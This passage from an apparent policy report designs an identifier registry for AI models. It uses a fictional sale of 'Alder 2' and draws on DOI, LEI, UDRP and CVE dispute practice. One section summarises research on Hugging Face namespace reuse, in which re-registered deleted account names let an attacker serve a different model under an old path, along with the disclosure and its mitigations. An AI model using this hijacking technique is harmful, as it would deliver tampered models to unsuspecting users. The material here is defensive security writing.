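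DOIs and LEIs avoid most of this trouble because their records can change hands separately from their prefixes. As a result, the prefix may not show who manages the identifier now. A DOI keeps the prefix of whoever first registered it, as Crossref's *What can often change but always stays the same* explains. An LEI's prefix shows which issuer first assigned the code, except in codes from before November 30, 2012, according to the LEI ROC. It has never identified the holder. The current issuer appears in a separate field, "Managing LOU" (local operating unit, the system's term for an issuer).

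Northfield's training runs show how someone could misread a prefix. The first stage of Alder 2's training has the identifier `ai:50.217/p6w3`, and Eastgate reserved the prefix `50.217` for Northfield. After the sale, Westmere controls that run's record, but Northfield keeps the prefix because it still uses `50.217` for other models. A regulator who sent questions to the prefix's holder would reach Northfield, which might no longer have the training data. Westmere would number its own runs under a new prefix, so one model's history would contain two prefixes, as an old journal's can.

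### Reused account names

On Hugging Face, the paths to an account's files begin with the account name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when someone deleted an account, its name became available again. A new holder could then take the name and publish different files under an old path.

Transferred models had the same weakness. When a model moves to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old path to the new one, so users may never learn of the move. But if the seller deletes its old account, a stranger can register the name and replace the redirect with their own files. In the Alder case, software that still requested `northfield/alder-2` could work normally for months after the sale and then load another party's model.

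Saraf and Balassiano found paths at risk in thousands of open-source projects, including some popular ones. They also found several affected models in each of three catalogues that draw on Hugging Face: Google's Vertex AI and Kaggle, and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They confirmed the problem on Vertex AI and Azure with test models, and afterwards removed the harmful code. They give no exact totals or user counts, and the only takeovers they report are their own tests. Their findings show that the weakness was widespread, but not how many people it exposed or whether anyone was harmed.

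The researchers told Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose original account no longer exists and stops customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but the article, published that September, describes no fix by either company and says the risk remained. Google's scan protects its own customers, not people who download models directly from Hugging Face. Unless Hugging Face permanently reserves deleted names, anyone who relies on a path alone risks another account taking it over.

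### Why an identifier must never be reassigned

Deleting a model's name causes errors when people follow old references to it, but an error at least shows that something is wrong. Reassigning the name is worse because it can send every old reference to a different model without warning. The new holder can't correct those references because they are in other people's reports and software.

An identifier should never be reassigned to another object, even after the original is gone. The LEI ROC applies this rule to companies that no longer exist, and Crossref requires an item to keep its DOI forever. If names are opaque, retiring them still leaves plenty for new objects, since eight characters chosen from 26 letters and 10 digits give 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, possible suffixes.

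Account names are scarcer because people want short, recognisable ones. A new company called Northfield might reasonably object if a deleted account permanently kept it from using that name. A platform could give the company the name `northfield` but permanently block paths that were already used, such as `northfield/alder-2`. Old references would then produce an error, and the new company would lose only a few model names.

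The rule doesn't help if the registry breaks it or an intruder changes the record, so references should also carry a hash. An audit report would cite `ai:50/k4v9t2mx` together with the manifest hash `sha256:7e41…b90c`, and a reader could check the downloaded files against the hash. The identifier is still needed because a hash doesn't lead to the current holder or a withdrawal notice.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend identifying a Hugging Face model by an exact commit as well as its path. If a stranger took over the path, the old commit would normally be missing from the new repository, so the download would fail instead of delivering the wrong model. They also advise organisations with sensitive systems to keep their own checked copy, which would survive if the original account disappeared.

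### When the host changes owner

On September 3, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal was still pending in early October 2026. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date, and regulators could still object.

The purchase changes who sets the rules for millions of names, including whether deleted account names become available again and how long redirects last. It doesn't transfer any of the models. Northfield would still own Alder 2 and control its account, and the path would stay the same even if Nvidia moved the files to its own computers.

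Nvidia has promised to keep the platform neutral. According to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), developers will remain free to choose their hardware, cloud provider and software for running models, and won't have to use Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* adds that Hugging Face will keep its brand and continue to host models from different developers. These commitments are useful, but neither report mentions one about names, redirects or old records. Reorganising the platform's accounts could break thousands of citations even if it continues to support every brand of chip.

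Nvidia also has a conflict of interest because it publishes models itself. It has put more than 500 on Hugging Face and competes with other developers there for attention. It would control the search results, the rules for disputed names and the removal of models. Nvidia may well treat everyone fairly, since it sells chips to many of these developers and benefits when open models spread, but developers would be relying on its goodwill.

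Holders would depend less on a host if they could take their identifiers with them when they left. A company can move its LEI from one issuer to another. DOIs can also move between the organisations that allocate them, as ARDC's *Transferring a DOI* explains for Australian research data. A Hugging Face path can't move, because it works only on Hugging Face. Northfield could copy Alder 2 to another host, but the old path in existing reports would still lead to Nvidia's platform. With an independent identifier, Northfield could change the address in one record, so portability is probably a better safeguard than a promise of neutrality.

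### Alder 2's record after the sale

Once Westmere has moved the files, the registry's record for the March snapshot would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `ai:50/k4v9t2mx` |
| Trained by | Northfield, with its LEI |
| Holder until January 14, 2027 | Northfield |
| Holder from January 15, 2027 | Westmere, with its LEI |
| Change recorded | January 20, 2027, with signed requests from both companies |
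| Manifest hash | `sha256:7e41…b90c` |
| Signatures | Northfield, March 2026; Westmere, January 2027 |
| Files | Westmere's site, from March 10, 2027 |

The identifier and the hash haven't changed, because the sale didn't alter the model. Quayside's link from its 4-bit copy to Alder 2 still works, and Quayside doesn't have to do anything.

The record needs both January dates, the one when the sale took effect and the one when it was registered. If the hospital had reported an incident on January 17, the registry would have listed Northfield as the contact, although Westmere already owned the model. With both dates, an investigator can later see who held the model that day and why the hospital contacted the other company. The registration date also makes backdating easier to notice. If the companies learned of a serious incident on January 18 and then registered a sale that supposedly took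 effect before it, the record would show that they registered the sale after the incident.

Northfield's March signature remains valid and attributable to Northfield. Northfield should not give Westmere its private key, because nobody could then tell which of them made a later signature. Northfield should retire any key it used only for Alder 2, without reporting the key as stolen, and Westmere should sign the same manifest with its own key.

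If Westmere instead bought the whole of Northfield, Northfield could continue as a subsidiary with the same LEI and remain the holder in Alder 2's record. If Northfield later merged into Westmere and ceased to exist, Northfield's LEI record should give the reason the LEI expired and Westmere's LEI. An investigator who found Northfield's name in an old audit could follow that link to Westmere.

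## Contesting identifiers and registry records

Northfield and Westmere both signed the request to transfer Alder 2, so the registry only had to check that the request was genuine. Other changes will have an opponent. People could dispute four different things about Alder 2, and no single body has the skills to decide them all:

| Question | Example | Evidence | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
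| Who may use the name? | A medical software company called Alder objects to "Alder 2" | Trademarks, dates of use, signs of bad faith | A panel of trademark lawyers, then a court |
| Who holds the model? | Northfield claims that Westmere never paid | The contract, bank and company records | A court, or an arbitrator chosen by both companies |
| Does one model derive from another? | A rival claims that Northfield copied its weights | Weights, training records, dated hashes | Technical examiners, then a court if the copying may be unlawful |
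| Is a recorded fact or finding wrong? | Northfield rejects the auditor's corrected score | Raw logs, test files, scoring code | The issuer or auditor, then an independent reviewer |

The answers don't depend on one another. Even if Northfield had copied the model, the corrected score of 93% could still be right. If Westmere had to give up the name "Alder 2", it would still hold the model. A registry should therefore attach each dispute to the entry it concerns rather than mark the whole model as disputed.

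### Who may use a name

Anyone who registers a domain name ending in `com`, or in many other top-level domains, agrees by contract to the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP). Under ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999), a trademark owner who objects to a domain name must prove three things:

1. The name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
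2. The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

Registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner at a profit is evidence of bad faith. Holders can defend themselves by showing that they used the name for a genuine product before they heard of the dispute. If the medical software company tried to take `alder2.com` from Northfield, Northfield could probably use this defense to keep it.

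The trademark owner chooses one of the organisations that ICANN has approved to run these cases, and a panel of one or three people decides. The trademark owner also pays, unless the domain holder asks for three panelists, in which case they split the cost. The panel can only cancel the registration or transfer it to the trademark owner. The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the decision, and the holder can stop the change by filing a lawsuit in that time. The holder can't transfer the domain to anyone else while the panel is considering the case.

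Panels issued 8,476 decisions in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025* (2026). A decision typically takes about two months from filing, and more than 8% of cases end without one, usually because the parties settle, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* (2026). Decisions in the second quarter of 2026 were up more than 11% from a year earlier (GigaLaw, 2026). The busiest provider is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. It handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, though that total includes cases under some national policies, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026).

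Trademark owners usually win domain name disputes under the UDRP. Domain Name Wire's *UDRP decisions up 10% in Q3* (2025) reports that panels ordered a transfer in 93.3% of decisions in the third quarter of 2025. Trademark owners may win this often because they bring strong cases, but they also choose the provider that handles the dispute. Their success rate was 97.4% at the Czech Arbitration Court and 94.0% at WIPO. Even if differences between the cases explain that gap, providers have a commercial reason to please the side that chooses them. A model registry could avoid this incentive by assigning providers at random.

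The UDRP also does not allow appeals to a second panel. A review by WIPO and the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain owners, unanimously supported adding an appeal process but warned that people could abuse it, according to Hogan Lovells' *Domain Name News November/December 2025* (2025).

Much of this procedure would suit disputes over the names of models and accounts. Holders agree to it in advance, it takes about two months, the decisions are public, and the loser can go to court. But a model registry shouldn't copy the remedies. A panel should be able to change the display name or the account name, but not transfer the identifier `ai:50/k4v9t2mx`, because old audits cite it. Cancellation is no safer. GigaLaw's *Domain Names in UDRP Cases Spike 41%* (2026) points out that anyone, even the same cybersquatter, can register a cancelled domain again.

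The UDRP is also a poor way to decide who owns something. One case in the Internet Commerce Association's *Descriptive AI-Branded Mark on Supplemental Register Dooms Complaint* fell outside the policy's scope because it was a governance dispute between affiliated companies. If Northfield claimed that Westmere had never paid for Alder 2, the registry should freeze the holder field and wait for an order from a court or arbitrator.

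### Whether a recorded fact is wrong

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system is a better model for disputes about facts. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so security teams can tell whether two warnings concern the same flaw. Nearly 500 delegated issuers assign the numbers and write the records. Many are software companies that number the flaws in their own products.

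Under the CVE Program (2022) policy, an objector first sends evidence to the issuer, which has three business days to acknowledge it and normally five more to decide. An objector who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the organisation that supervises the issuer, then to a higher one, and finally to a council that can decline to hear the case. The CVE Program (2025) updated this policy in July 2025 after complaints that the process was complex and opaque.

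A contested record can stay visible with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), program members who display such a record must show both the tag and the explanation.

In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), a member of the program's board counted these tags. Of 40,480 records numbered for 2025, 120 had the tag in January 2026, or about 0.3%. Issuers had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute, about 13% of the 138 contested records. For 2024, they had withdrawn 82 of 187 contested records, or 44%. The counts leave out disputes that ended with a correction and no tag, so they don't show how often objectors succeed.

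The CVE process is weak because the first judge of a dispute often has a stake in the outcome. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assign the CVE numbers for flaws in their own software. In February 2026 they received their first dispute, from someone who had reported a problem and thought it deserved a number. In *a CVE dispute* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), curl's lead developer argues that issuers shouldn't assign a number to a purely theoretical problem, because every number creates work for security teams around the world. The argument is reasonable, but a software maker can also have a selfish reason to make it. An issuer's refusal isn't always final. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a case where one issuer challenged another's handling of a report and eventually published the record itself.

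A model registry should copy the visible tag, but an independent reviewer should hear any dispute in which the issuer has a financial interest. The reviewer could check the auditor's corrected score by running the scoring code on the stored answers. An audit opinion is a matter of judgement, so the registry should leave it in place and publish Northfield's reply beside it.

The registry also needs separate labels for "disputed" and "unconfirmed", a distinction that the CVE Board has discussed for its own records. For example, the claim that Quayside's 4-bit copy came from Alder 2 is unconfirmed, but nobody disputes it.

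### A claim that Northfield copied Alder 2

In November 2026, two months before the sale to Westmere, another fictional developer, Brantwood, claims that Northfield made Alder 2 from Brantwood's own model, Rowan. Rowan's identifier is `ai:51/h2x6p9fc`, which the registry already lists as a possible relative because of a fingerprint match. The two companies could offer four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
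|---|---|---|
| Northfield's signature | Northfield signed these files | Who trained the model |
| A dated hash of the weights | The weights existed by that date | Who made them, and whether they existed earlier |
| Training records | A plausible path from random weights to Alder 2 | Whether Northfield left something out |
| Descent tests | The two models are probably related | Which came first, and whether a licence allowed the copying |

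The fingerprint match is weak evidence if it came from a search of the whole registry, because a real parent could appear alongside about five false matches. A second, different test would help. Suppose its errors were independent of the first test's, and it found every real relative but wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs. It would leave one real match and an average of 0.05 false ones, so a match that passed both tests would be real about 95% of the time (1/1.05).

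Since even a real match doesn't show who copied whom, an examiner should also compare both models with likely common ancestors.

Dates can narrow the possibilities. Northfield began training Alder 2 on September 2, 2025. If an independent service timestamped a hash of Rowan's weights in August 2025, Rowan can't be a copy of Alder 2. But if Brantwood's first timestamp is from May 2026, Northfield could still have copied Rowan, because Brantwood may have kept the model for a year before hashing it.

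Northfield's best defence is its training records. An examiner could repeat the first segment of training to see whether random weights lead to Northfield's first checkpoint, then repeat some later segments. If Northfield had started from Rowan, it would have had to invent records of early training and join them to the copied weights. Choi and colleagues detected such joins, though only in a small model. The examiner could also compare the first checkpoint with Rowan. A strong resemblance that early would be very hard to explain if Northfield had started from random weights.

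"Copied" could also mean that Northfield trained Alder 2 on Rowan's answers. Tests of the weights would probably not detect this. Brantwood would need logs of Northfield collecting the answers, or would have to find the answers in Northfield's training data.

Neither company will want to give its weights or data to a competitor, so they could appoint an independent examiner:

1. The companies agree on the tests and thresholds before anyone sees a result.
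2. Each company gives its weights to the examiner, who checks them against the manifest hash in the registry. This stops either company from submitting a different model.
3. The examiner runs the tests on a computer with no internet connection.
4. Northfield opens training-data shards that the examiner has picked at random, with Merkle proofs that they belong to the data it committed to.
5. The examiner publishes the scores and conclusions with a hash of the full logs, and keeps everything else confidential.

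If 2% of the shards contained Rowan's answers, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of those shards about 98% of the time (1 − 0.98^200). The sample can't reveal data that Northfield never declared.

The examiner decides only the technical question of whether Alder 2 came from Rowan. If the evidence shows that it did, the registry should record the link. A court would still have to decide whether Northfield did anything wrong, because Brantwood might have released Rowan under a licence that allows derivatives.

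### What the registry should display in the meantime

While the examiner works, Alder 2's record could include these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `ai:50/k4v9t2mx`, active |
| Disputed entry | Starting checkpoint: "None; random weights" |
| Claim | Brantwood: Northfield made this model from `ai:51/h2x6p9fc` |
| Reply | Northfield denies this |
| Evidence so far | Fingerprint match, direction unknown |
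| Dates | Filed November 9, 2026; decision due January 29, 2027 |

The identifier keeps working, and the hospital has no reason to stop using its tool, since a dispute over a model's origins provides little information about its safety.

A competitor could file a baseless claim to scare off Northfield's customers. A reviewer should therefore check that the claimant has some evidence before the tag appears. This check should take no longer than the eight business days in the CVE policy. The registry could also publish findings of abuse, as UDRP panels do when a trademark owner uses the process in bad faith to take someone's domain. The panels made 26 such findings in the third quarter of 2025. After a decision, the tag should move to the record's history. A deadline for the decision also matters, because some CVE records remain disputed indefinitely, which the CVE Board has acknowledged is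 a problem.

Brantwood's claim would still be open when Westmere bought Alder 2 from Northfield in January. The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) lets a holder transfer a domain during a lawsuit if the buyer agrees in writing to accept the court's decision. If a model registry set the same condition, Brantwood couldn't stop the sale just by filing a claim, but Westmere would be bound by the outcome.

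### When registries disagree

A court in one country might order its AI office to remove Alder 2's record while an office abroad keeps it. In the design from *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, both registers use the same identifier but follow local rules, so each could show its own status. Anyone who looked up Alder 2 would see that one country had withdrawn the record and the other had not. The registers can reasonably differ on legal decisions, but they should agree on facts about the model. If one lists it at 16 bits and the other at 4, at least one is wrong.

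Some courts can make orders that affect more than their own country's register. The 2001 paper *Realspace Sovereigns in Cyberspace* explains that US law lets a trademark owner bring a case against a domain name itself, even if the dispute has little to do with the United States. A court where Eastgate is based might likewise order it to delete Alder 2's record for everyone. Copies of the registry in other countries would keep the history available.

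Governments may also refuse to accept the authority of each other's courts. ICANN faces a similar problem with intergovernmental bodies, which often claim immunity from national courts. Its *Draft Updates to Implement EPDP Curative Rights Recommendations* (2026) would let a domain holder who loses to such a body take the case to arbitrators, who would consider it afresh. Two AI offices that disagreed about a fact could also use arbitrators.

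Another kind of conflict arises when Eastgate and Marram each name the same model. There are at least three ways to handle it:

| Approach | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the first issuer | Simple, and leaves one name | Rewards speed, even if a stranger registered the model with poor information |
| Link the duplicates | Old citations of both names still work | Somebody has to confirm that the models are identical |
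| Allow different local statuses | Each country can apply its own law | Leaves two unconnected names |

The CVE rules improve on the first approach. The issuer with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that issuer declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation can direct another issuer to assign one. If two issuers can't agree, the lowest-level organisation that supervises both decides. When issuers merge duplicates, they consider which number came first and which one people use more, then withdraw the extra number.

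A model registry should let the developer's chosen issuer assign an identifier first, and link any duplicates that still appear. One identifier would redirect to the other, so a search for incidents would find the reports under both. Issuers can confirm a duplicate by matching manifest hashes if the model is downloadable, but would have to rely on the developer to confirm it if the model is closed. Local statuses would then record only legal differences.

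### Who can overrule the root

Most disputes can be appealed to a higher level of the hierarchy, but there is no higher level to hear a complaint about the root. In August 2001, ICANN transferred control of Australia's `au` domain from its manager, Robert Elz, to a new organisation despite his objection, according to *ICANN as Regulator*. The root of an AI registry could likewise take the prefix `50` from Eastgate despite its objection. That might be right if Eastgate had failed, but Eastgate would still need a way to appeal.

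ICANN's bylaws include such checks, which have mattered more since the US government gave up its oversight role in 2016. Someone harmed by an ICANN decision can ask an independent panel whether it broke the bylaws, but the panel can't overturn a decision just because it was unwise. Groups that represent governments, internet users, domain businesses and others can jointly reject ICANN's budget or remove its directors, but this requires groups with different interests to agree.

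The CVE system shows that a root's funder can matter more than its formal rules. The CVE Board approves the rules and can expel issuers, but the non-profit MITRE runs the central services under a contract with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its funding would lapse the next day. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA extended the contract that night. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025), the extension meant the $57.8 million contract could run until March 2026.

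Board members told The Record that the US government was one of 470 contributors and didn't set the program's policy. By one count, US taxpayers had paid to create only about 9.6% of recent records. But every issuer depended on the central services, so a funder with no vote on policy could still have stopped the system.

Government Technology reported that the scare led some board members and others to launch a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to make the program more independent. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract, and sources believe that the program now has a protected line in CISA's budget. The program still depends on one government, however, and a summary of the article on daily.dev says that even board members can't see the contract's details.

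Vidal and Monperrus propose that a non-profit run the AICID registry and also settle disputes, so it would judge complaints about its own mistakes. They name no outside body to hear appeals. The main protection is that the data and software would be open, so dissatisfied members could leave and run a copy.

### State, multi-stakeholder or competing roots

If governments ran the root, they could fund it with taxes and compel developers to register, and courts and legislatures could correct its mistakes. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* proposes something close to this, a foundation that AI offices would fund and govern. But governments that distrust one another might not accept a shared root, and a powerful government could use it against foreign developers or let its funding run out, as nearly happened with CVE.

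A multi-stakeholder root, with developers, auditors, users and governments on its board, would be harder for any one of them to control. It would also be slower and couldn't force anyone to register. Large developers might dominate it anyway, because they can afford to send staff to every meeting.

Competing roots would let issuers leave one that treated them badly, and if one root failed, the others would keep working. But two roots could each give the prefix `50` to a different issuer, and `ai:50/k4v9t2mx` could then refer to two different models. *Realspace Sovereigns in Cyberspace* predicted in 2001 that governments would have reasons to set up their own domain name roots, and that the split would greatly reduce the system's value. Twenty-five years later, nearly everyone still uses the same root, probably because a name is much more useful when it leads everyone to the same place.

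A multi-stakeholder root is probably the best choice for AI models, if it has very little power. It would reserve prefixes, publish the list of issuers and replace issuers that fail. Other bodies would handle disputes over names, holders, lineage and the facts in a record, and an independent panel would review the root's own decisions. Organisations in several countries would keep copies of the root's list, so that one of them could take over without reassigning any prefix.

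To avoid depending on one funder, the root could take no more than 20% of its budget from any one of them and hold a year's costs in reserve. If its largest funder left, the reserve would replace the lost funding for five years.
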